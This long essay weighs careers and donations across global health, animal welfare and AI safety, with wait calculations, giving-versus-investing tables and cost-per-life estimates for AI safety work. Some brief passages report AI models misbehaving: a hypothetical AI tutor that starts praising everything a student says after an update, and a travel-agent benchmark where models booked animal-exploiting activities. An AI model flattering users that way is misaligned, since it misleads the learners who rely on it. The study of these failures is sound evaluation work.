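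Suppose a health ministry has ten reviewers for new medicines, and each can handle four applications a year. If AI raises applications from 40 to 200 a year, the ministry will fall 160 behind in the first year. Helping the ministry train reviewers or accept decisions by trusted regulators abroad could speed up the approval of many treatments at once. This work would be useful even if AI progress stalled, because slow approval already delays medicines. It would be wasted mainly if AI transformed the ministry's work before the reform was finished.

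Rethink Priorities recommends funding AI tools together with the local staff and infrastructure needed to use them. It also suggests investing in AI for government only where the political will exists to act on what the tools find. For instance, software that detects tax fraud achieves little if officials refuse to collect from powerful families.

Conrad, the funder of meat alternatives, similarly advises grantmakers to ask which obstacle would matter most if science suddenly became much faster, and to fund more work on it. For cultivated meat, this favours work on policy and regulation. If AI raised the chance of cheap cultivated meat by 2035 from 10 to 40 percent (invented numbers), a campaign that prevented a ban would be four times as likely to matter, while a scientist working on the recipe might contribute less. Conrad's advice works best if AI speeds up science before it overturns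 politics, which Dickens doubts.

Conrad also recommends that funders look beyond their usual strategies for projects that could do 10 or 100 times as much good if AI arrives soon. Conrad advises grantmakers to get to know people who work on AI, and to use AI to do perhaps ten times as much background research on each decision. Conrad compares the situation to the 2024 American election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, but most health and climate funders had not prepared for what he might do and were surprised by the cuts to foreign aid.

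Animal testing offers similar jobs. The US Environmental Protection Agency has committed to ending tests on mammals by 2035. According to *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 survey of work on AI and animals, the difficulty is proving to regulators that AI-based methods predict harm well enough to replace the tests. That process is slow and expensive, and a better model alone won't finish it.

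### Influencing AI on behalf of the poor and of animals

Advocates for poor countries can try to change who benefits from AI. Rethink Priorities wants more research on patents and access to technology, on the mining of minerals for AI, and on how automation would affect trade. This work suits economists and lawyers more than people who run health programmes. Others can improve the models directly. In the Center for Global Development's panel discussion *Evaluating AI* (2025), Mohammed Husain of OpenAI said that models sometimes give medical advice that makes no sense in a particular country. He added that OpenAI struggles to collect material in less common languages, so local organisations that write good tests have something AI companies want.

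The equivalent field for animals is small and new. AI for Animals, now called Sentient Futures, started in late 2023. By 2025, its largest conference had drawn more than 300 people, and more than 300 had completed the FutureKind fellowship, a training programme. But at most about a dozen people spent any of their full-time work on how transformative AI would affect animals, and most of them were building the field instead of running projects that could change what happens to animals.

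*I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* rates about 80 organisations on their influence over AI and their concern for animals. The most influential ones mostly score low on concern. Anthropic gets 4 out of 10 because its guidelines for Claude mention animal welfare, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta get 2. An AI tool assigned most of the scores, with some corrections by hand, so the scores are better for spotting a broad pattern than for comparing two companies.

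One of the field's more practical products is a set of tests for AI models. Most consist of questions about animals, but *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do. Ten models acted as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For example, a customer might want an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the options would include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with the lowest at 19 percent.

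Low scores don't necessarily mean the models are indifferent to animals. The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a low score partly reflects an agent following the customer's request. The models were also inconsistent, avoiding swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent. The researchers found that models did better on activities whose cruelty had received more publicity.

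When the researchers told the same models that they worked for a travel company that cares about people, animals and places, the scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points. Advocates could therefore achieve something by persuading travel companies to add a few sentences of instructions, without changing how anyone trains a model. The effect would last only as long as a company kept the instructions, and whether advocates can influence the values of later models is much less certain.

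The research agenda on transformative AI and animals distinguishes two ways a project can fail. The project's goal might turn out to be bad for animals, or people might be unable to reach it without causing other harm. For example, even if it is a good idea to have a rule that AI must not create ecosystems full of species whose young mostly die soon after birth, animal advocates have far too little influence to pass it. Gaining that influence could change their movement in ways that matter more than the rule.

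### Does the work expire when AI improves?

A common criticism is that anything people build around today's AI will soon be out of date. Penda's trial ran from April to July 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by the time the results came out a year later, much better models existed. In Togo, the method lost nearly all its advantage over choosing by district once the model or the phone data was about 18 months old.

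The people who run these services can usually replace the model and keep the rest. A new model wouldn't supply Jacaranda's agreements with public clinics, its on-call nurses or the trust of mothers. So the graduate would gain experience that stays useful for longer by negotiating with county health officials than by fine-tuning the software that sorts messages. But if every mother eventually has a phone with an excellent AI doctor, the whole service may become unnecessary.

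Replacing the model also makes evaluation harder, because trial results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Han Sheng Chia of the Center for Global Development imagines an AI tutor that teaches well until an update makes it praise everything a student says. Trials before and after the update would reach opposite conclusions about whether AI helps students learn. Chia and others therefore want organisations to continually check whether the model behaves as intended, whether people use it and how it affects them, and to run slower trials of whether it improves their lives. Jacaranda already tracks how many of its messages arrive and how many questions get resolved, and Williams reports that this tracking caught problems in Ghana.

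Groups such as OpenPaws and AI Impact Hub help animal advocates use AI. Harris expects this to be useful, but mostly for helping advocates carry out their existing plans faster, and thinks the plans themselves need to change.

### Are the animal projects ready for money?

The field of AI and animals has been better at attracting people than at giving them work, because most of its ideas still need the research that Vaintrob and West called for. Some people in the field worry that funders will lose patience if it keeps producing conferences and fellowships with few results. That danger could grow if a lot of money arrives at once. Conrad expects Anthropic's stock market listing to release enough money that funding for animal welfare or global health might double, and thinks there may be as little as nine months to prepare projects that could use it.

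Defenders can point out that a field has to train people before it can run projects, and that a dozen part-time researchers cost very little. Tests like the travel agent one are also ready now. For more speculative projects, a sensible safeguard is to write down the assumptions at the start and agree on what evidence would end the work. For instance, a group that lobbies AI companies might decide to stop if two successive models don't follow the guidelines it helped write.

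Harris also suggests building capacity that would be useful in many futures, such as general skills and financial reserves. This is a good answer to uncertainty, but a charity that saves $1 million for a crisis isn't using that money to help hens today, and the crisis may come too quickly for anyone to spend the reserve well.

### Are people just defending the jobs they have?

Someone who has spent ten years on malaria has strong personal reasons to conclude that AI makes malaria work more important. They know the field, their friends work in it, and leaving would mean starting again. They can always find some connection to AI, and funders excited about AI may reward them for it. The 94 health organisations that promoted AI while probably using older methods suggest that organisations can easily adopt the AI label before they change their work.

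Conrad worries that advice for grantmakers who stay in their field might itself be "a form of being in denial". Harris, who moved from animal advocacy into AI safety and related work, thinks denial is common among advocates who have heard the arguments about AI. Some ignore the subject because they don't understand it or don't know what to do, and others look for reasons to continue with their existing plans.

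The best argument for staying in one's field is that experience is valuable and hard to transfer. Conrad thinks a grantmaker who knows animal welfare well would probably be worse at funding AI projects than someone hired from an AI nonprofit. Harris accepts that a few people may be unusually well placed to help if AI comes late, but doubts that this is true of many advocates who expect it soon. Few people understand both fields and are willing to act, so those people may be more useful preparing for early AI.

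A person's motive doesn't determine whether their plan is good. Someone may stay in malaria work out of habit and still be right that regulators need help. But people tend to judge their own plans generously, so they should compare the adapted job with at least one job outside their field, and ask the opinion of someone with no stake in the answer.

### Questions to ask about a job offer

The graduate could put these questions to any of the organisations that want to hire her.

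1. **What limits your results today?** If the answer is money or political support, a better AI tool may not help much. If it is staff time, it might.
2. **What does AI do here, and what would happen without it?** An organisation that can't answer may be using the word mainly to raise funds.
3. **What is your best evidence, and what did it measure?** A randomised trial of patients' health counts for much more than the number of users. She should also ask which version of the tool it tested.
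4. **When will the first people or animals benefit?** A long delay needs a good reason, such as building something that nobody could build quickly later.
5. **If next year's AI could do my main task, what would still be useful?** Good answers include relationships, legal permissions, stocks of equipment and skills she could take elsewhere.
6. **Is the work still worth doing if AI progress stalls?** If it isn't, she is making a bet on timelines and should know how large it is.
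7. **What would make you change the plan or stop?** She should be wary if nothing would.
8. **Would I choose this job if I had no history in the field?** Only she can answer this one, preferably after talking to someone who left.

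## Is it better to wait and let AI do the work later?

The graduate could also turn down every offer for now, take a well-paid job instead, and save most of her salary. She could then decide how to use her money and time once AI has changed the world and the situation is clearer. This advice assumes that AI will make most work cheaper, so an hour of effort will achieve more in 2035 than in 2027. It also assumes that AI will change laws, prices and technology so much that today's plans will no longer fit. Someone can accept both assumptions without believing that AI will end malaria or kill everyone.

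Even if she has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a campaign, waiting has value because she can see which happens and then choose. If she had to commit herself today, the two possibilities would cancel out and her present plan would still be her best guess. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) proves a version of this for companies deciding when to install AI, showing that greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable even if the average forecast stays the same. This is a sound reason to wait, but whether she should depends on what she would lose in the meantime.

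### The wait calculation

The argument for delaying research comes with a formula that began with space travel, as the business professor Mollick explains in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. A ship with today's engines would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, while a fusion-powered ship might take less than fifty, so anyone who left now would be overtaken by people who left later.

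Suppose a study takes four years with today's tools, and AI that arrives in two years could do the same work in one. A team that waits for the AI finishes in three years, a year before a team that starts now.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the general rule in 1999, partly as a joke. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer and the researchers wait s months before buying one, they finish after

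s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Waiting helps only if the job would take more than 26 months today. If it would take 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a faster computer and run the job on it for 26 months, which saves 3.25 months. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* applies the same trade-off to AI companies, which can start training a model early or wait for better chips.

In early 2025 an AI safety researcher applied the idea to their own field in *You should delay engineering heavy research*, and suggested assuming that coding time halves every year. The table shows what the 1999 formula gives at that rate and two others, for a four-year project that AI can speed up from start to finish.

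| Time needed halves every | Start now if the project takes less than | Best wait for a four-year project | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 26 months | 16 months | 42 months |
| 12 months | 17 months | 18 months | 35 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | 23 months |

If improvement is steady, the best time to wait before starting is never more than about 37 percent of the time the project would take today, however fast the improvement is. The formula therefore supports delaying a four-year project by a year and a half at most, which is much shorter than waiting until AI has transformed the world.

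The forecast can also be wrong. *Simulations* (2012) includes a similar calculation and warns that Moore's law, the trend it relies on, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the AI in the first example takes five years to arrive instead of two, the team that waits finishes in six years, two years later than if it had started at once.

### When starting now is faster

One of Mollick's readers pointed out that a research team can change its tools partway through a project, unlike a ship, which can't change its engine on the way. This changes the result of the first example. If the team starts now, it has done half the work when the new AI arrives, and the other half takes six months. It finishes after two and a half years, six months earlier than if it had waited. Waiting still saves labour, because the team works for one year instead of two and a half, so it makes sense if the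 team has something better to do for the first two years.

AI can't speed up every part of a study. Suppose a malaria study needs two years to follow patients and, at today's speed, two years for analysis, but AI halves the analysis time every year. If the team starts now, the analysis begins in month 24, takes six months and ends in month 30. If the team waits a year, the analysis takes only three months, but the study ends in month 39. The team should therefore collect the data now and leave the analysis until last. Waiting would also lose some data, since nobody can go back in 2032 to test children's blood for the infections they had in 2027.

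Whether to wait also depends on when the results are needed. If a health ministry won't use a study's results for five years, the researchers can wait for better tools. But if the ministry will choose its malaria strategy in 18 months, a rough study now is more useful than an excellent one in three years.

People also learn by doing the work. Mollick spent years building games that teach business skills, and thinks he could have waited, because AI can now do much of what his team's software did. But he says he couldn't have got an AI to help him build a game without spending those years learning how. The AI safety researcher reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and judged about half of them badly timed. One was 56 pages long, when 15 quickly written pages might have been enough. The researcher still counted building lasting skills as a good reason to start now, along with finding security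 flaws before attackers do and removing obstacles to other people's research.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when AI developers should pause to do safety research. In the model, stronger AI could triple the productivity of that research without changing the best time to start. Waiting was better only if knowledge gained early would also go out of date.

### Can a field pause and start again?

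In Tewari's model, the benefit of a new AI system is the AI's quality multiplied by the organisation's skill at using it, and waiting improves only the quality. As an invented example, suppose a chain of clinics has a skill level of 1, next year's AI will have a quality of either 1 or 3 with equal odds, and installing it costs 2. If the clinics wait, they will install the AI only if its quality is 3, so they gain 3 − 2 = 1 half the time, and waiting is worth 0.5. If a small trial now costs 0.2 and raises their skill to 1.5, they gain 1.5 × 3 − 2 = 2.5 half the time, and the trial is worth 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05. A trial that taught the clinics nothing would waste money.

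If a whole field paused, it would also lose people it already has. Suppose 100 people work on malaria nets and 20 percent leave each year without being replaced. After five years, 33 remain. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the organisation's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. Even at that unusual speed, the field would need more than three years to get back to 100 people, and most of them would be new.

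Their relationships would take longer to rebuild. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that required close coordination with the Against Malaria Foundation, the national malaria programme and other funders. GiveWell had supported the foundation for more than 15 years. GiveWell also says its larger and more experienced team could investigate the grant more deeply than it could have even two years earlier.

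Bed nets in the Congo last about 18 to 24 months. If the people who distribute them stopped for three years to see what AI would bring, most families would go at least a year without a working net.

AI could make a pause less harmful by keeping good records and training newcomers quickly. That might be enough in a field that consists mainly of reading and calculation. But a provincial health officer who has worked with the same person for ten years won't necessarily trust a replacement, human or AI, after a long break.

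### Should donors give now or invest?

Money is easier to store than expertise, and it can grow. In February 2025, a biologist who had pledged to donate part of their income started the discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* The biologist reasoned that if superintelligence came soon, whether it went well or badly, they could do little to help anyone by 2040, so they should give now.

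The commenter Caleb Maresca argued for saving. AI might make human labour almost worthless and raise the returns on capital, leaving billions of people without work or savings. A donor who had invested could then do much more for them, and perhaps for animals too. Jackson Wagner thought this future was too specific to bet on. He preferred to spend before or during the AI transition, while people can still influence the outcome. During the transition, donors will know more about what matters, but so will everyone else, and the best opportunities may already have funding.

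The table shows how these possibilities combine for a donor who invests $1,000 for five years. All the numbers are invented.

| After five years | Chance | The $1,000 has become | Good per dollar compared with today | Equivalent donation today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints investors | 40% | $900 | 100% | $900 |
| AI's wealth reaches nearly everyone | 25% | $4,000 | 5% | $200 |
| AI enriches owners and leaves many without work | 20% | $4,000 | 120% | $4,800 |
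| A catastrophe makes giving impossible | 15% | Nothing | None | $0 |

On average, investing is worth as much as donating $1,370 today, so the donor should wait. But $960 of that comes from the future in which owners get rich and many people lose their jobs. If that future is only 10 percent likely and widely shared wealth is 35 percent likely, the average falls to $910 and the donor should give now. Hardly anyone can estimate these chances to within ten percentage points, so high returns during an AI boom don't justify waiting on their own.

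### What does the new AI money change?

Donors also have to consider what other donors will do. Anthropic went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the charitable commitments of the company and its employees were worth about $144 billion at the share price on 23 November, $12 billion less than four days earlier. The cofounders' separate pledges were worth another $112 billion at the initial price.

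Most of this money can't reach charities yet. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the cofounders face limits for up to a year. The company's own fund has no timetable for paying out, and the cofounders' pledges aren't legally binding. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. It is unclear how much of that would go to global health or animals.

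Some funders are already spending more because they expect this kind of money. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the funder raised the amount from $175 million. It expects many more donors later, so it wants to save lives now, while doing so is cheaper, and give charities time to grow. A secondary reason is that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that global health needs fewer donations. The prospect of AI is thus leading the funder to spend sooner rather than wait. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a "one-off surge" and accepts that the later money may never arrive.

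One result is GiveWell's largest grant ever, $276 million for 92 million mosquito nets in the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects it to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100, and thinks half of the nets would not have been distributed without it. Coefficient Giving (2026) paid $212 million of the total and says that 10 of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no funding for the next round of campaigns.

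Each additional donor becomes somewhat less valuable as more money becomes available. GiveWell used to fund programmes that did at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, but in 2026 it lowered that threshold to 6. A dollar given to the least effective programme GiveWell funds therefore does a quarter less good than before. Coefficient Giving has halved its own threshold, to what it estimates is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale.

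Suppose a donor could give today, when the threshold is 6, or invest for a year at 10 percent. Waiting is worth 1.1 × 4.5, or 4.95, if the AI money arrives and the threshold falls to 4.5, and 8.8 if the money doesn't arrive and the threshold returns to 8. The donor should give now if the chance of the money arriving is above about 73 percent. This calculation leaves out the value of helping charities grow before then, which makes giving now look better. GiveWell says near-term needs still far exceed what it expects to raise.

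New money from AI may make an additional worker more valuable. Coefficient Giving thinks a big question will be whether there are enough fundable plans, and leaders ready to carry them out, to use that money well. Suppose an experienced manager creates a programme that can spend $2 million a year at 8 times the benchmark, and the money would otherwise have gone to something at 6 times. The manager adds as much good each year as a donor who gives about $670,000 at 6 times the benchmark. This applies only to people who create good uses for money. Someone who fills a post that another applicant would have filled equally well adds much less. The manager's programme may also go unfunded if the AI money doesn't come.

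This weakens the case for the graduate taking a well-paid job and saving her money. If AI makes other donors very rich, her savings will matter less, and her ability to run a malaria programme could matter more.

### What can wait?

Waiting is right for work that AI will probably do well, that nobody needs soon and that teaches the people doing it little of lasting use. Examples include writing custom software to organise old studies and reviewing the literature for a decision that a ministry will make in 2032. The AI safety researcher suggests testing such projects by writing down why the work has to happen this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

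Waiting is wrong when people or animals need help now, as with bed nets or cage-free reforms. It is also wrong for work that stays slow even with better tools, such as earning a health ministry's trust.

Many jobs include both kinds of work. At the net charity, the graduate could put off building a tool to predict where nets will wear out early and spend the next year visiting villages to record how long their nets last.

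## If other work keeps its value, is AI work still worth more?

Even if mosquito nets and cage-free campaigns will keep much of their value whatever AI does, the graduate might still do more good in the AI safety job. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán set this objection aside when they argued that AI doesn't make other work useless. The critic who raised it thought the main argument for AI work is simply that AI is so important.

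AI could be the most important event of the century and still be very hard for one more person to influence, so its importance alone doesn't show that AI work is worth more than other work.

### When does a discount change the ranking?

Suppose that before considering AI's effects, the graduate thinks the farm-animal job would do twice as much good as the best AI job she could get, so she values them at 2 and 1. She estimates that AI will leave the farm-animal job with 42 percent of its value, close to what a long career kept in an earlier example with a 10 percent yearly risk of disruption. That reduces its value to 0.84, so the AI job is better. If the farm-animal job instead keeps 60 percent of its value, it is worth 1.2 and remains the better choice.

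So far she has discounted only one of the jobs, but AI safety work can lose its value too. Suppose a research result takes two years to reach the companies that could use it. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent each year, the chance that the result arrives in time is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If a method developed on today's models also has only an even chance of working on the systems that matter, the AI job keeps about 40 percent of its value.

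| Share the farm-animal job keeps | Its value | If the AI job keeps 100% | If it keeps 70% | If it keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.32 | AI job is better | AI job is better | AI job is better |
| 42% | 0.84 | AI job is better | Farm-animal job is better | Farm-animal job is better |
| 60% | 1.2 | Farm-animal job is better | Farm-animal job is better | Farm-animal job is better |

The two discounts needn't be equal. AGI might interrupt a cage-free campaign, but AI safety work is meant to influence AGI itself. Safety work therefore loses its value mainly if it comes too late or doesn't fit the final systems. The graduate should also check that her original estimate for the AI job didn't already include this discount. If she initially thought the AI job was a thousand times better, no discount in the table would change her choice.

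### What does the ranking depend on?

80,000 Hours acknowledges that factory farming and global health would rank higher without its assumptions about AGI, future generations and uncertain attempts to prevent catastrophe. Counting future generations makes the largest difference. Its career guide gives a deliberately oversimplified example in which humanity lasts another 100 million years, with one generation per century, for a total of a million future generations. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would then do more good than a huge number of mosquito nets.

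This favours preventing extinction in general, though, and AI work is not the only way to do that. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a solar storm or attack that cuts off electricity over large areas. The preparations include backup radios and plans for growing food without modern industry. One version of their model, based partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference, gave an 88 percent chance that the 30 millionth dollar spent on these preparations would do more for the long-term future than another dollar for AI safety. Another version, using one researcher's own inputs, gave about 50 percent. Denkenberger works for a group that promotes such preparations, and the inputs are mostly guesses, but the same is true of many estimates that favour AI.

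The answer can also depend on how much someone values animals. 80,000 Hours reports that one campaign spent about $85 million over ten years and has spared around a billion hens from cages, or one for every 8.5 cents. At that price, the $3,000 that can save a child's life would spare about 35,000 hens. Someone who thinks sparing those hens matters more than saving one child's life should fund the hen campaign over nets, and should make the same comparison with any AI project that is said to save lives cheaply. Future campaigns may cost more per hen if advocates persuaded the easiest companies first.

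Short timelines make AI work more urgent but leave a newcomer less time to contribute. Personal fit also matters, since someone may achieve far more in a job that suits them.

### How much does AI safety cost per life saved?

Some people argue that AI safety is a better way to save lives than global health, even if only people alive today count. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them, reducing its probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that AI safety work saves a life in the present generation for between $16 and $12,000, compared with $900 to $7,000 for the health programmes GiveWell has assessed.

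The AI figures come from unpublished results. But a year later, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) listed the inputs to a closely related model. The table multiplies that model's central values, assuming that an AI catastrophe kills everyone.

| Step | Central value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe within 100 years | About 5.4% |
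| Share of that risk removed by doubling all safety work, from 500 researchers to 1,000 | 3% |
| Share removed by one extra researcher, who adds 1.4 times the average | 0.0084% |
| Share removed if hiring one researcher leads to 2.3 in total | 0.019% |
| Lives saved on average | About 84,000 |
| Cost of one researcher's career | $6 million |
| Cost per life saved | About $71 |

At $71 a life, AI safety would be more than 50 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's recent grant for nets in the Congo, which should prevent a death for every $4,100. But the calculation includes the work of 2.3 researchers and the cost of only one, which Denkenberger and colleagues admit could overstate AI safety's cost-effectiveness. It also counts everyone alive today as saved, although many would die of old age before a catastrophe late in the century.

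The result changes enormously with a few plausible adjustments. Each row below keeps the changes above it.

| Adjustment | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| None | $71 |
| Pay all 2.3 researchers | $164 |
| Lower the risk to 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | About $2,350 |
| Assume that doubling safety work removes only 0.1% of the risk | About $70,000 |

The superforecasters' figure may well be too low, since they have underestimated AI progress more than most other groups. But the last adjustment doesn't depend on their forecast. Denkenberger and colleagues used a range of 0.1 to 10 percent for the effect of doubling safety work, an effect nobody has measured. They tested how sensitive their 2021 results were to the electricity inputs but not to the AI inputs.

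Hazem (2026), a university student choosing a career, made a newer estimate in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*. He calculated that a new graduate who went into AI safety would do as much good as someone who gave GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. He assumed that AGI would arrive around 2033, leaving the graduate 3.6 working years. Because beginners produce less, he counted those as only 1.7 years of an average researcher's output. He also assumed a 30 percent chance that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job.

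Most of the $5.1 million comes from counting future people. Hazem counted about 90 billion lives at stake, only 8 billion of them those of people alive today. If we count only those 8 billion, the graduate saves about 300 lives. If employing her costs $200,000 a year, an invented figure, that is about $2,400 a life, which is somewhat better than nets.

Hazem had cited the forecasting group Samotsvety for a 0.75 percent risk of AI catastrophe. Then a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25 percent. With that figure, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, the cost falls to about $70 a life. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The correction helps the case for AI safety, but it also means that one mistaken input had changed the answer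 by a factor of 33.

A large funder's figure suggests that AI work may not always be worth more. In public evaluations of the 2022 paper's preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, one reviewer objected that a mediocre project can look excellent if it is compared only with a poor case for AI safety. Denkenberger's team replied with a benchmark from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which put the cost-effectiveness of its last and least effective dollar against existential risk at $200 trillion per world saved. Divided among 8 billion people, that is $25,000 a life, about six times the cost of saving one with nets. Such a grant could still be excellent for someone who counts future generations, and better AI projects may cost much less per life.

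Another argument for AI safety starts from the value of a life. The economics paper *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* notes that US government agencies value an average American's life at $10 million or more. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each. But *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* explains that the two numbers measure different things. The $10 million reflects what Americans would give up to be safer, and can justify spending on AI safety instead of on consumption. A donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets has to compare what it costs to save a life with each.

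Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average. Health charities would need $400 billion to save that many at $5,000 each, if they could use that much. AI safety work is the cheaper way to save people alive today if it can reduce the risk by one point for less than that. Many people in AI safety would expect to do it for far less, but they can't cite a past case where anyone measured such a reduction.

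### Should rough estimates override measured results?

Randomised trials have shown that bed nets prevent deaths from malaria. An AI safety researcher can show that a method made a model more honest in a test, but not that it made human extinction less likely. A reply in the forum discussion *Is there an AI safety GiveWell* argues that no estimate of how much a donation reduces extinction risk could come close to GiveWell's rigour, because readers would disagree widely about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results.

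80,000 Hours has become more cautious about such numbers. In 2016 it scored AI risk as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. It later stopped publishing numerical scores. It explained in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that the calculations weren't really the basis for its views and suggested misleading precision.

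Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take such estimates literally even when they are unbiased. They should combine each estimate with what they already know about how much good projects usually do, and give a rough estimate less weight. Suppose the graduate expects an unfamiliar project to be about as good as nets, give or take a factor of 10. A calculation then makes an AI project look 100 times better, but could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. On a scale where each step multiplies the good by 10, the calculation says 2 steps, her expectation is uncertain by 1 step and the calculation by 2. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on this scale, her new best guess is

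2 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.4 steps

which makes the AI project about 2.5 times as good as nets instead of 100. If the calculation were uncertain only by a factor of about 3, or half a step, her best guess would be about 40 times.

Defenders of AI work can answer that ordinary charities are a poor guide to projects that might prevent extinction. If the graduate thinks unfamiliar projects could easily be 100 times better or worse than nets, the same rough calculation makes the AI project 10 times as good. A donor who demanded trials would also never pay to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The forum commenter who was so sceptical of AI safety estimates still called them underrated, because people have to state their beliefs to make them.

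Taylor (2022), in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, tried many combinations of beliefs and found that AI safety work looked extremely valuable under nearly all of them. The exceptions required confidence in several pessimistic claims at once, such as that the work is very unlikely to help and that humanity will soon die out anyway. But Taylor was comparing AI safety with an ordinary academic career, and admitted having no idea whether it was better than other careers chosen for their impact. A commenter added that much of the value came from assuming a vast future, an assumption that would also favour work on pandemics.

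Even someone who accepts the estimates has to be comfortable with a high chance of achieving nothing. A commenter on Hazem's post cited the default settings of a Rethink Priorities tool, which give a small AI safety project a 96.4 percent chance of having no effect and a 30 percent chance that any effect it does have is harmful. That leaves about a 2.5 percent chance of helping and a 1.1 percent chance of doing harm. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the expected harm cancels more than 40 percent of the expected benefit.

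Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. On this view, the graduate should be able to explain how earlier work backfired and how hers would avoid doing the same before she takes the AI safety job. Dickens considers this more important than adjusting the numbers in a model.
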